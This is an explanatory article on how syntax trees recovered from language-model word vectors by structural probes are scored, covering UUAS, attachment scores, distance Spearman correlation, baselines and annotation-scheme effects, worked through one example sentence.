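# Scoring syntax trees recovered from language models: the metrics and the simple baselines

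## Dependency trees, word vectors and the structural probe

A syntax probe is a small trained function that recovers the grammatical structure of a sentence, in the form of a tree, from the vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model computes for the words. Linguists have drawn such trees for large collections of text, so researchers can score a recovered tree by comparing it with the linguists' version. The best-known syntax probe is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019) applied to two language models of the time, ELMo and BERT, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They concluded that both models encode whole syntax trees in the geometry of their word vectors. How far the scores support that conclusion depends on what they measure and how well much simpler methods score.

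### Dependency trees and treebanks

A dependency tree describes a sentence as a set of links, or edges, between pairs of words. Each edge joins a head to a dependent, the word it governs. In "red meat", *meat* is the head and *red* is its dependent. Every word has exactly one head except the root, the word at the top of the tree, which has none. A sentence of n words therefore has n − 1 edges. Most annotation schemes also label each edge with its grammatical relation.

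Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are rusty". It is a close relative of one that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used to show that English verbs follow structure and not mere word order. The verb is plural because *keys* is plural, although the singular *cabinet* stands right next to it. Under Stanford Dependencies, a scheme for English that de Marneffe and Manning (2008) set out in the *Stanford typed dependencies manual*, the sentence has six edges:

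| Head | Dependent | Label |
|---|---|---|
| keys | The | det (determiner) |
| keys | to | prep (prepositional modifier) |
| to | cabinet | pobj (object of a preposition) |
| cabinet | the | det (determiner) |
| rusty | keys | nsubj (nominal subject) |
| rusty | are | cop (copula, the linking verb) |

The root is *rusty* rather than the verb. When a form of *be* merely links a subject to a description, de Marneffe and Manning make the description the root and attach both the subject and the verb to it. In one of their examples, "Bill is big", *is* depends on *big*.

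The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. From *cabinet* to *are*, for instance, the path runs through *to*, *keys* and *rusty*, which makes four edges. The full set of distances for the sentence is:

| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | are | rusty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **keys** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
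| **to** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **the** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| **cabinet** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| **are** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **rusty** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Tree distance and linear distance (the difference between two words' positions) can differ widely. *Cabinet* is next to *are* in the sentence but four edges from it in the tree, while *keys* and *rusty* are five positions apart but share an edge. The verb is also closer in the tree to *keys*, the noun it agrees with (distance 2), than to *cabinet*.

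A treebank is a collection of sentences together with their trees. Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, an English corpus whose annotators drew trees of nested phrases rather than dependencies. Software then converts the phrases into dependencies using hand-written patterns, which the Stanford NLP Group's *Stanford Dependencies* page describes. The gold tree, which counts as the right answer in scoring, therefore depends on both the annotators and the conversion rules. The manual defines several variants of the scheme, some of which add edges that make the result no longer a tree. The example above follows the "basic" variant, which always gives a tree.

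Work on other languages mostly relies on Universal Dependencies, a project that grew out of the Stanford scheme. Its November 2025 release had 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to the project's *Download UD treebanks* page. The next release, in May 2026, had about 2.3 million sentences (Zeman 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*).

The two schemes disagree about prepositions. In the Universal Dependencies guidelines, a preposition depends on its noun, so *to* would hang from *cabinet*, and *cabinet* would hang directly from *keys*. Only one of the six edges changes, with keys–cabinet replacing keys–to, but 12 of the 21 distances between pairs of words change, each by one. Hewitt and Manning had such disputes in mind when they chose to probe for distances instead of heads. They reasoned that a model could follow another convention on prepositions and still encode roughly the same global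 structure. That seems fair, though the score still comes from a single gold tree that follows one convention.

### Word vectors and what a probe is for

A language model represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, and 1,024 in the larger version and in ELMo. Earlier systems such as word2vec and GloVe give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. This non-contextual embedding doesn't encode the word's position or neighbours in a given sentence. The two occurrences of *the* in the example would therefore get identical vectors (ignoring capitalisation), although one belongs with *keys* and the other with *cabinet*.

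A contextual model takes the whole sentence as input and returns one vector for each word, so the two occurrences of *the* get different vectors. ELMo does this with a recurrent network, which processes the words in order. BERT uses a transformer, in which each word's vector can draw on all the other words at once. Both were trained on raw text, without any trees, on tasks close to predicting words. Both also have layers, each with its own set of vectors, so a probe result applies to one layer of one model. BERT splits some words into pieces. Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of the pieces to get one vector per word, and they regard their BERT results as a lower bound for that reason.

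One way to test whether these vectors contain syntax is to examine a model's behaviour. Linzen and colleagues gave a recurrent network the words before a verb and trained it to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It erred in fewer than 1 percent of cases, but this does not by itself show mastery of grammar, because networks that received only the nouns erred in fewer than 5 percent. These baselines did well because sentences are often short and the subject is often right beside its verb. The difference became large only when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb.

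To probe a language model, a researcher leaves it unchanged, collects its vectors for sentences with known structure, and trains a much smaller model, the probe, to predict that structure from the vectors alone. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the 2019 paper, explains that a successful probe shows that the vectors encode a property in a form this type of probe can extract, but leaves open whether the language model "learned" the property. With enough capacity and enough gold trees, a probe could also learn to parse by itself and use the vectors only as a description of the words. Hewitt and Manning accept that a deep network would almost certainly recover more accurate trees than their probe does, but they use only a linear map because they want to test a narrow hypothesis about geometry.

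### The distance probe

The hypothesis builds on the fact that the distance table determines the tree: the pairs of words at distance 1 are the tree's edges, and all the other distances follow from them. If the distances between a model's word vectors matched the tree distances, one could recover the tree from the vectors. But word vectors hold a lot of information besides syntax, so Hewitt and Manning look for the match only after applying a linear map, which can shrink or remove the directions that hold other information.

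The map is a matrix B with k rows and m columns, where m is the length of the word vectors. Multiplying the vector h_i of word i by B gives a new vector Bh_i with k entries. In the main experiments k equals m. When they varied k, Hewitt and Manning found no further gain in parsing accuracy beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, so whatever the probe uses takes up a fairly small part of the space. The predicted distance between words i and j is

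||B(h_i − h_j)||² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j)).

The probe computes the squared distance between words i and j by subtracting one word's vector from the other's, multiplying the difference by B, squaring each entry of the result and adding up the squares. This squared distance is never negative, and it is the same from i to j as from j to i. It can be zero for two different vectors if B maps their difference to zero.

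Training looks for the B that brings these predictions closest to the gold distances:

minimise over B: Σ_ℓ (1 / |s_ℓ|²) Σ_{i,j} | d(w_i, w_j) − ||B(h_i − h_j)||² |

Here ℓ runs over the training sentences, |s_ℓ| is the number of words in sentence ℓ, and d(w_i, w_j) is the tree distance between words i and j. The absolute value makes this an L1 loss, so each error counts in proportion to its size. If the probe puts *cabinet* and *are* at 2.5 when the tree has them at 4, the error is 1.5, and an error of 3 would count twice as much. The loss divides by squared length because the number of word pairs grows with the square of sentence length. The seven-word example has 49 ordered pairs and a forty-word sentence has 1,600, so without the division long sentences would dominate the training.

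Hewitt and Manning fit B by gradient descent with the Adam optimiser, using batches of 20 sentences and at most 40 passes through the training data. If a pass does not improve on the best loss so far on a separate development set, they divide the learning rate by ten. They use the same B for every sentence and evaluate it on test sentences that were not used in the fitting.

For a new sentence, the probe produces a table of predicted distances, with values like 1.3 and 2.8 where the gold table has whole numbers. The recovered tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that joins all the words at the smallest total predicted distance. One standard procedure for finding it goes through the pairs from the shortest distance upwards and adds each pair as an edge, unless a path already connects the two words. Suppose that five of the example's edges come out below 1.5, and that the probe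 places *keys* and *rusty* at 2.6, *cabinet* and *are* at 2.3, and all other pairs further apart. The procedure first adds the five short edges, which leaves two groups, *The keys to the cabinet* and *are rusty*. It then joins them with the shortest remaining link, cabinet–are, which is the tree's one wrong edge. If the probe had placed *cabinet* and *are* at 2.8 instead, the tree would have been entirely correct, even with keys–rusty at 2.6 where the gold distance is 1, because the tree depends only on the order of the distances.

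### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance matched tree distance consistently better than ordinary distance, which would seem the more natural choice. They left the reason open, but Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* that ordinary distance cannot represent a tree that branches.

Points in ordinary space can match every distance in a tree only if the tree is a simple chain, with no branching. In the example, *keys* has three neighbours in the tree, *The*, *to* and *rusty*. Each is at distance 1 from *keys*, and any two of them are at distance 2 from each other. In ordinary space, two points that are each 1 away from *keys* and 2 away from each other must lie on a straight line with *keys* in the middle. So *to* and *rusty* must both lie directly opposite *The*, which puts them at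 the same point when they should be 2 apart.

Squared distance avoids the problem. Coenen and colleagues prove that any tree with n nodes then fits exactly into n − 1 dimensions. Their construction puts the root at the origin, gives each edge its own direction at right angles to all the others, and places each dependent one unit from its head along that direction. In the example, *rusty* is at the origin, *are* is one step away, and *cabinet* is three steps away in other directions (to *keys*, to *to*, to *cabinet*). The path from *cabinet* to *are* therefore has four perpendicular unit steps. By Pythagoras, the ordinary distance is 2 and the squared distance is 4, which is the tree distance.

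They also show that for any power below 2, some tree has no exact fit. For powers above 2, they show that an exact fit always exists, but they know of no simple description of its geometry. The directions don't need careful choosing, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. These results make squared distance reasonable to look for, but they are not evidence that a given model has the structure. The fit they measured in BERT was loose. The average squared length of an edge, ideally 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, mentions one possible explanation for such geometry, which is that the difference between two transformed word vectors encodes the relation between the words.

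Squaring the distances does not change the minimum spanning tree read off a trained probe, because squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers. Hewitt and Manning point out that one can take square roots after training without altering any of their scores. Fitting the probe with ordinary distances, however, would produce a different B.

### The depth probe

A minimum spanning tree has no root, and its edges have no direction. It may join *keys* to *rusty* without showing which word governs the other. To find the root and the directions, Hewitt and Manning train a second probe on depth, the number of edges between a word and the root. In the example, *rusty* has depth 0, *keys* and *are* have depth 1, *The* and *to* have depth 2, *cabinet* has depth 3 and the second *the* has depth 4.

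The predicted depth of word i is ||Bh_i||², the squared length of its transformed vector. Training again minimises absolute errors, but over single words, so the sum is divided by sentence length instead of its square. When two words share an edge, the deeper one is the dependent, and the word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root. In the idealised construction above, one arrangement of points gives both distance and depth, since the root is at the origin and every word's squared length equals its depth. The actual distance and depth probes have separately trained matrices, so their predictions need not agree, and their scores evaluate two different maps.

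### The claim and its dependence on baselines

Hewitt and Manning conclude from the two probes that suitable transformations exist for ELMo and BERT, "providing evidence that entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". They claim that the space encodes how close each word is to every other word in the tree, not just which word governs which. They describe encoding all of these distances as an extremely strict notion of syntactic knowledge.

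No score for recovered edges, distance correlation or root identification can establish this alone. For vectors of length 1,024, a square B has more than a million entries, all learned from gold trees. Some of its success may come from that training, and some from regularities of English, in which many words attach to a neighbour. Hewitt and Manning therefore included baselines, and their abstract reports that the transformations exist for the two models "but not in baselines". The baselines were representations that should help a parser but cannot parse by themselves, including a chain of neighbouring words, non-contextual embeddings, and such embeddings passed through an untrained network. If these had done as well as ELMo and BERT, the experiment would have given evidence about English word order and the flexibility of B, but little about what the models had learned.

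## The share of tree edges recovered

Hewitt and Manning score a recovered tree mainly by its undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), which is the share of gold edges that the tree contains. "Undirected" means that an edge counts whichever of its two words the probe takes for the head, and "unlabelled" means that the grammatical relation plays no part. For a test set, the formula is

UUAS = Σ_s |E_s ∩ Ê_s| / Σ_s |E_s|

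where E_s is the set of gold edges of sentence s and Ê_s is the set of edges in its minimum spanning tree. This is the version that Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) give in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. It pools the edges of all sentences, so a long sentence weighs more than a short one.

The faulty tree in the previous section joins *cabinet* to *are* where the gold tree joins *keys* to *rusty*. It has five of the six gold edges, so its UUAS is 5/6, or 83 percent. On the Penn Treebank test set, Hewitt and Manning obtained 77.0 percent for ELMo, 79.8 for the smaller BERT and 82.5 for the larger one.

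UUAS needs no separate penalty for wrong edges. For a sentence of n words, the gold tree and the recovered tree both have n − 1 edges, so each wrong edge means a gold edge was missed. In *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) suspected that a middle layer of BERT scored well because the probe proposed so many connections that some were right by chance, and they asked for a score that penalises false positives. But a probe cannot raise its UUAS this way, because a spanning tree has a fixed number of edges.

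### What direction and labels add

People who build parsers normally use two stricter scores. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that receive the right head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) also requires the right relation. The root word is scored too, and counts as correct if the parser makes it the root, so the example has seven decisions to score instead of six.

Suppose a probe finds all six edges of the example but picks *keys* as the root. UUAS is 100 percent, but the edge between *keys* and *rusty* points the wrong way, so both words have the wrong head and UAS is 5/7, or 71 percent. If the probe picked the second *the* as the root, only *The* and *are* would keep their heads, and UAS would fall to 29 percent while UUAS stayed at 100. In general, a wrong root that is d edges away from the right one reverses d edges and gives d + 1 words the wrong head.

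In "The dog chased the cat", both nouns depend on the verb, and only the labels show which is the subject and which is the object. A tree with those two labels swapped would still score 100% on UUAS and UAS, but not on LAS.

The structural probe can produce directed trees if its distance and depth probes are combined. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) allows edges only from a word with smaller predicted depth to one with greater predicted depth, then chooses the directed tree with the smallest total predicted distance. DepProbe, introduced in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022), replaces the depth probe with a linear map that predicts which of the 37 Universal Dependencies relations each word has to its head. The word most likely to be labeled "root" becomes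 the root. The tree then grows outwards from it, each time adding the word with the shortest predicted distance to any word already in the tree.

These two methods can turn the same distances into different trees. The faulty distances from before put *cabinet* 2.3 from *are* and *keys* 2.6 from *rusty*. If the root and the order of depths are right, DepProbe starts at *rusty* and adds *are* under it, then *cabinet* under *are*, *to* under *cabinet* and *keys* under *to*. The one wrong edge gives three words the wrong head, so UAS is 57 percent while UUAS is 83 percent. The method of Kulmizev and colleagues gets all seven heads right. *Keys* cannot go under the deeper word *to*, so it goes under *rusty*, and *cabinet* goes under *to*, which is nearer to it than *are*.

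Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared both methods on a multilingual version of BERT in 13 languages. DepProbe averaged 67 UAS, and the depth-based method scored 3 points higher, which they attributed to its more complex way of building the tree. DepProbe's average LAS was 60, so roughly one in ten of the correctly attached words had the wrong label. A full parser, which adjusts BERT itself, reached 91 UAS and 88 LAS. It has 183 million adjustable parameters, compared with about 127,000 for DepProbe.

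Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested whether the labelled score (LAS) adds information beyond the unlabelled one (UAS) by measuring how well a probe's scores predict those of the full parser when both learn from one language's treebank and then parse another language. DepProbe's LAS correlated with the parser's LAS at 0.97. For UAS, the correlation was 0.94 with DepProbe and 0.91 with the depth-based method. From the rank correlation, they estimate that the treebank with the higher DepProbe LAS is the better of two candidates for the parser 94 percent of the time. Labels improved the predictions, but the unlabelled scores were already good predictors, and the comparison did not include UUAS.

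Some labels are also fairly easy to get right. DepProbe came close to the full parser on relations such as determiners and auxiliaries. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute this to the small, closed sets of words that express these relations. A probe hardly needs the rest of the sentence to label *the* as a determiner. DepProbe's label accuracy for the copula was 85 percent in English, where the word is nearly always a form of *be*, and 65 percent in Japanese, where the words used often serve other relations too. The parser had a clearer lead on clausal relations, such as a clause that serves as a subject.

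### The chance level

A tree drawn at random still recovers some gold edges. A sentence of n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of words, and any tree joins n − 1 of them. If all pairs are equally likely to be joined, the probability for each is

(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 2/n.

Each gold edge is one of these pairs, so the expected UUAS of a random tree is also 2/n, which is 29 percent for 7 words, 10 percent for 20 and 5 percent for 40. A random tree therefore recovers just under two gold edges on average, however long the sentence is (1.7 of 6 edges for 7 words, 1.95 of 39 for 40).

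Scoring well above chance takes little knowledge of syntax, so a UUAS of 80 percent on a 20-word sentence is not impressive merely because it is eight times chance. Joining each word to the next recovers four of the example's six gold edges, or 67 percent, compared with 29 percent by chance. This linear chain also scores far above chance on a whole corpus, so it is a more informative baseline than a random tree.

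### Choices behind a reported score

The treatment of punctuation is one reason two UUAS figures for the same model can differ. Hewitt and Manning follow the usual practice of ignoring punctuation when they compute UUAS. Dropping a punctuation mark can split a tree if the path between two words runs through that mark. Vigneaux and colleagues, who used a modified version of Hewitt and Manning's code, note that the evaluation then reconnects the tree with extra edges, which no annotator drew. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues keep punctuation in both training and scoring because they are interested in the full parsing task. Whether that raises or lowers a score depends on whether the probe attaches punctuation more accurately than it attaches words.

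Papers also differ in how they prepare the text and the word vectors. The Penn Treebank has special symbols and extra spaces that ordinary text does not. Hewitt and Manning feed its sentences to the models unprocessed and average the vectors of each word's pieces. Vigneaux and colleagues first restore the natural spelling, then match the model's pieces to the treebank's words character by character and take a weighted average of their vectors.

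The choice of layer has a larger effect. Hewitt and Manning trained a probe on every layer and reported the seventh for the smaller BERT and the fifteenth and sixteenth for the larger, but they did not say which data they used to pick them. It is cleaner to pick the layer on development data and then score it once on the test data. Vigneaux and colleagues pick by development UUAS, and they also test vectors taken halfway through a layer's computation. For the smaller BERT, the best vectors came from one of these halfway points, between the seventh and eighth layers. Picking on the test data would probably raise the score only slightly, because the Penn Treebank test set has 47,332 scored edges. The sampling error on a score near 80 is therefore about 0.2 points, or somewhat more because errors cluster within sentences.

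The choice of layer may change which model scores higher. Pal and Pawar report last-layer scores of 66.65 for the smaller BERT and 60.10 for the larger, using a linear probe on the English Web Treebank, a Universal Dependencies treebank of web text. Hewitt and Manning, using each model's best layer, had the larger model ahead by 2.7 points. The treebanks differ too, so the layer may not be the whole reason for the reversal, but a ranking of models by UUAS means little unless the layer is given.

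| Source | Model | Treebank | Layer | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | BERT, smaller | Penn Treebank, test | 7 | 79.8 |
| Hewitt and Manning | BERT, larger | Penn Treebank, test | 15 | 82.5 |
| Vigneaux and colleagues | GPT-2, smallest | Penn Treebank, development | best | 77.6 |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | BERT, multilingual | English Web Treebank, development, with punctuation | 6 | 78 |
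| Pal and Pawar | BERT, smaller | English Web Treebank | last | 66.7 |
| Pal and Pawar | BERT, larger | English Web Treebank | last | 60.1 |

Newer models don't always score higher. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports peak scores of 56 to 67 percent for 13 language models on the validation set of the English Web Treebank. Vigneaux and colleagues used the same treebank and training procedure for each model and found that GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scored 3 points lower than the smaller BERT. UUAS measures how well one kind of linear map can recover a tree from a model's vectors, and a larger model may hold the same information in another form, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-J knows less grammar.

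The training objective also affects the share of edges recovered, even when the model, the layer and the size of the map are fixed. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, trained the same kind of matrix B with a loss taken from the parsing literature. For each sentence, this loss is the total predicted length of the gold tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree. With the faulty distances from the example, the two trees differ in one edge, and the loss is 2.6 − 2.3 = 0.3. The loss is zero when the gold tree is itself a minimum spanning tree. The structural probe's loss would still push every distance towards its exact value, but the new loss only requires joined words to be near each other and other pairs to be far enough apart.

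On the last layer of multilingual BERT, this change improved UUAS in seven of nine languages, including by 11.1 points in English. The vectors were the same, so the gain cannot come from extra syntax in them. The structural probe's UUAS is therefore not the highest score a linear map can reach. Hall Maudslay and colleagues add that their figures are not comparable with Hewitt and Manning's, because the treebank, layer and amount of training data differ.

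The stricter parsing scores have the same problem. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (2026) describes experiments in which language models write out a parse as text. An answer the software cannot read scores zero, and the predicted edges need not form a tree. The paper notes that its UAS and LAS are comparable with other results only where the scoring choices match.

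### The effect of the annotation scheme

The gold tree is also a choice. Moving from Stanford Dependencies to Universal Dependencies replaces the example's edge keys–to with keys–cabinet. This changes the score of the linear chain, although the chain itself stays the same:

| Edge of the linear chain | Stanford Dependencies | Universal Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| The–keys | gold | gold |
| keys–to | gold | not gold |
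| to–the | not gold | not gold |
| the–cabinet | gold | gold |
| cabinet–are | not gold | not gold |
| are–rusty | gold | gold |
| **UUAS** | **4/6 (67%)** | **3/6 (50%)** |

A perfect Stanford tree would score only 5/6 against the Universal Dependencies version. In practice, a probe trains on the same scheme it is tested on, so B can adapt to the convention, at least partly. One can measure how far it can adapt.

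Kulmizev and colleagues did so by probing the same models under two schemes. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words such as nouns and verbs directly to each other, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) makes function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries the heads. In SUD, the root of the example is *are*, which governs both *keys* and *rusty*, and *cabinet* depends on *to*. The researchers trained probes on multilingual BERT and on separate ELMo models for 13 languages, including Arabic, Basque, Swedish and Turkish, and scored the directed trees by UAS.

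UD trees were easier to recover than SUD trees on average. The difference was 3 points in BERT's seventh layer and a statistically significant 4 points for a learned weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese it exceeded 10 points in the best layers. SUD trees tended to be easier to recover in Basque, and neither kind was clearly easier in Finnish, Korean or Turkish. The average difference is about as large as the one between the two sizes of BERT in Hewitt and Manning's results, so the choice of convention can affect the score as much as the choice of model.

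Kulmizev and colleagues ruled out treebank size and general parsing difficulty as explanations for the difference between UD and SUD. The difference hardly changed when they cut every treebank down to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest. A full parser that adjusts BERT during training reached 89.9 UAS on UD and 89.6 on SUD, and its LAS was slightly higher on SUD. Neither of the parser's differences was significant.

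They attribute UD's advantage to the height of the trees, the longest path from the root down to any word. Function words that act as heads add levels. The example has a height of 3 in UD and 4 in SUD. Across the treebanks, the average height was 4.20 in UD and 5.91 in SUD, but the difference varied widely by language. Japanese went from 4.40 to 8.18, while Turkish, which uses word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words, went only from 3.01 to 3.37. UD's advantage tended to be larger in languages whose trees grew more under SUD, with a correlation of 0.82 over the 13 languages.

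They also considered whether UD merely has easier edges. A preposition in UD attaches to its own noun, usually a few words away, while in SUD it attaches to whatever the whole phrase modifies, which is often ambiguous. But UD moves that ambiguity to the noun, which now has to attach to whatever the phrase modifies, and the probe's accuracy on nouns did not drop correspondingly.

Kulmizev and colleagues take the result to mean that the models' representations fit UD better. But the result may depend as much on the probe as on the representations, because taller trees contain longer distances and a single linear map has to fit all of them. The full parser scores nearly the same under both schemes, which suggests that BERT's vectors are a good enough starting point for either one once training can reshape them. So a lower probe score under one scheme is weak evidence that the model lacks the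 corresponding structure.

### Every edge counts the same

UUAS gives each edge the same weight. Suppose a recovered tree attaches the second *the* to the preposition *to* instead of *cabinet*, but is otherwise correct. It scores 83 percent, the same as the tree that joins *cabinet* to *are* instead of *keys* to *rusty*. The misplaced determiner would hardly affect anyone's reading of the sentence, but the other tree loses the link between the main subject and its predicate and wrongly joins the singular noun to the plural verb.

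Because UUAS counts every edge equally, the most common relations affect it most. In Vigneaux and colleagues' edge counts for the Penn Treebank test set, determiners, adjectives, nouns that modify other nouns and the two relations of a prepositional phrase make up 49 percent of all scored edges. Subjects, including those of passive verbs, make up 9 percent. A probe that missed every subject but recovered every other edge would therefore score 91 percent, well above any score in the table of results. Adverbial clauses, clausal complements and relative clauses, which link whole clauses, together make up less than 4 percent of the edges. A single UUAS figure does not show which of these relations the probe recovers, or how many sentences have a fully correct tree.

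UUAS also does not distinguish a near miss from a large error. In the example, the probe missed the edge between *keys* and *rusty* by 0.3, but it would have scored the same if it had put the two words at a distance of 20. Only six of the sentence's 21 word pairs are gold edges. The other fifteen affect UUAS only when they displace a gold edge from the spanning tree, so placing *cabinet* and *are* four edges apart instead of three does not in itself change the score.

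## Correlation between predicted and true distances

Distance Spearman (DSpr), the second score for the distance probe, uses every pair of words in a sentence, not just those that share an edge. It is high, with a maximum of 1, when words that are far from a given word in the gold tree also get large predicted distances from it. On the Penn Treebank test set, Hewitt and Manning report 0.83 for ELMo, 0.85 for the smaller BERT, and 0.86 or 0.87 for the larger one, depending on the layer.

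### Spearman correlation

The Spearman correlation measures how well two lists of numbers agree in their order. To compute it, one replaces each number with its rank in its own list, starting from 1 for the smallest. Tied numbers get the average of the ranks they occupy. The correlation is then

ρ = Σ_j (r_j − r̄)(s_j − r̄) / √( Σ_j (r_j − r̄)² · Σ_j (s_j − r̄)² )

where r_j and s_j are the two ranks of item j and r̄ is the average rank. It is 1 if the orders agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

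Linear distance can serve as a crude prediction of tree distance, since it needs neither a language model nor training. For the first word of "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the distances and their ranks are:

| From *The* to | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | are | rusty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
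| Linear distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The average rank is 4. The products of the deviations from 4 add up to 16.5, and the squared deviations add up to 27 for tree distance and 28 for linear distance, so ρ = 16.5 / √(27 × 28) = 0.60. The largest error is in the rank of *rusty*, which comes last by linear distance even though *rusty* and *to* are equally far from *The* in the tree.

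ρ depends only on the order of the distances, so a probe could double or square them all without changing it. A high correlation therefore supports a weaker claim than the structural probe's hypothesis, which is that squared distances match tree distances in size. Pal and Pawar compare sizes by dividing each pair's predicted distance by its gold distance, so that an exact match gives 1, but they use this ratio for visualisation and not as an overall score.

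### From single words to a test set

DSpr starts with one such correlation for each word, between the predicted and gold distances from that word to the words of its sentence. Hewitt and Manning then average the correlations over all sentences of the same length, and finally average the results for lengths 5 to 50:

DSpr = (1/46) Σ_{n=5}^{50} (average ρ over all words in test sentences of length n)

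Hewitt and Manning leave out sentences with fewer than five words because these are too simple, and those with more than 50 because they are rare in the test data. Each sentence length has equal weight in DSpr, however many sentences have it, whereas UUAS pools all edges. The two scores may also cover different words, since Hewitt and Manning mention leaving punctuation out of UUAS but not out of DSpr. For the depth probe they report a similar score, norm Spearman (NSpr), which compares the predicted and true order of the words by depth.

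DSpr computes a separate correlation for each word, so it never directly compares the distance between *keys* and *rusty* with the distance between *cabinet* and *are*. Correlating all 21 pairs of the example at once instead gives 0.23 for linear distance. Some papers describe DSpr only as a correlation between predicted and true pairwise distances, which could mean either calculation.

### A word's distance to itself

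The calculation for *The* included its distance to itself, which is zero in both rows. Any probe of this kind gets that distance right, because the difference between a vector and itself is zero whatever B is. Without it, the correlation for *The* falls from 0.60 to 0.35. The other words of the example lose too:

| Word | ρ with self-distance | ρ without |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| keys | 0.51 | 0.19 |
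| to | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| the | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| cabinet | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| are | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| rusty | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| **Average** | **0.53** | **0.24** |

For *are* and *rusty*, linear distance is slightly worse than useless, but the free zero lifts both to 0.33.

The size of the effect depends on sentence length. Without ties, the formula for ρ simplifies to 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Adding the self-distance raises all other ranks by one in both lists, so Σd² stays the same while n grows. For a sentence of n words, this gives

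1 − ρ_with = (1 − ρ_without) · (n − 2)/(n + 1).

The shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by three eighths for a 7-word sentence and by a seventh for a 20-word sentence. For a sentence of n words, distances unrelated to the tree would score 3/(n + 1) on average instead of 0, which is 0.38 at 7 words and 0.07 at 40. Averaged over lengths 5 to 50, this chance level would be about 0.15.

Hewitt and Manning do not make clear whether DSpr includes each word's distance to itself, which is always zero. Their training loss divides by |s|², which counts each word's pairing with itself, and a program that correlates whole rows of the two distance tables would also include the zeros. If they computed DSpr this way, all their reported values are higher than they would be without the self-distance, including those of the baselines, and the lowest values are raised the most. In a 20-word sentence, removing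 the self-distance would lower a score of 0.85 to 0.825 and the linear chain's 0.58 to 0.51. The ranking of methods would stay the same, but the differences between them would be somewhat larger.

Leaving out the self-distance also causes a problem, because the correlation is then undefined for some words. In "She gave him books yesterday", all four other words depend on *gave*, so their gold distances from it are all 1. Identical numbers have no order, and the correlation function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns no number for them. The evaluation would have to skip such words. With the self-distance, the correlation for *gave* is defined, but it is 0.71 for any order of the four predictions (if none are tied), so it carries no information about the probe.

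### Distant pairs and exact edges

In a 20-word sentence, only one pair of words in ten shares an edge, so the other pairs largely determine DSpr. The two faulty trees of the previous section both have a UUAS of 83 percent, but their distances differ in how well they correlate with the gold distances. Including each word's distance to itself, the correlation is 0.96 for the tree with the misplaced determiner and 0.60 for the tree that joins *cabinet* to *are*.

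The determiner error changes six distances by one edge each. The other error changes all ten distances between the subject phrase and *are rusty*, by up to three edges. The resulting tree scores 0.60, hardly better than the 0.53 for linear distance. DSpr thus penalises an error more when it misplaces more of the sentence, which UUAS cannot do.

DSpr can also stay the same when an edge is corrected. In the earlier example of a recovered tree, increasing the distance between *cabinet* and *are* from 2.3 to 2.8, past the 2.6 between *keys* and *rusty*, was enough to correct the tree. If all the remaining pairs are more than 2.8 apart, that change doesn't affect how any word ranks the others by distance. *Cabinet* is still the second-nearest other word to *are*, and *are* is still the third-nearest to *cabinet*. UUAS rises from 83 to 100 percent, but DSpr doesn't change.

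Only a perfect ranking guarantees the correct tree. If a probe orders the distances from every word correctly, apart from ties, then any wrong link is longer than each gold edge on the path between the two words it joins, so the spanning tree never uses it. A probe can still recover the tree with an imperfect ranking. For example, a probe that puts joined words at distance 1 and all other pairs at 5 recovers the whole example tree, but its correlation is only 0.88, again including the self-distance. If the short distances varied at random among themselves, and the long ones did too, the tree would still be perfect but the correlation would average 0.76.

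### Why Hewitt and Manning test all distances

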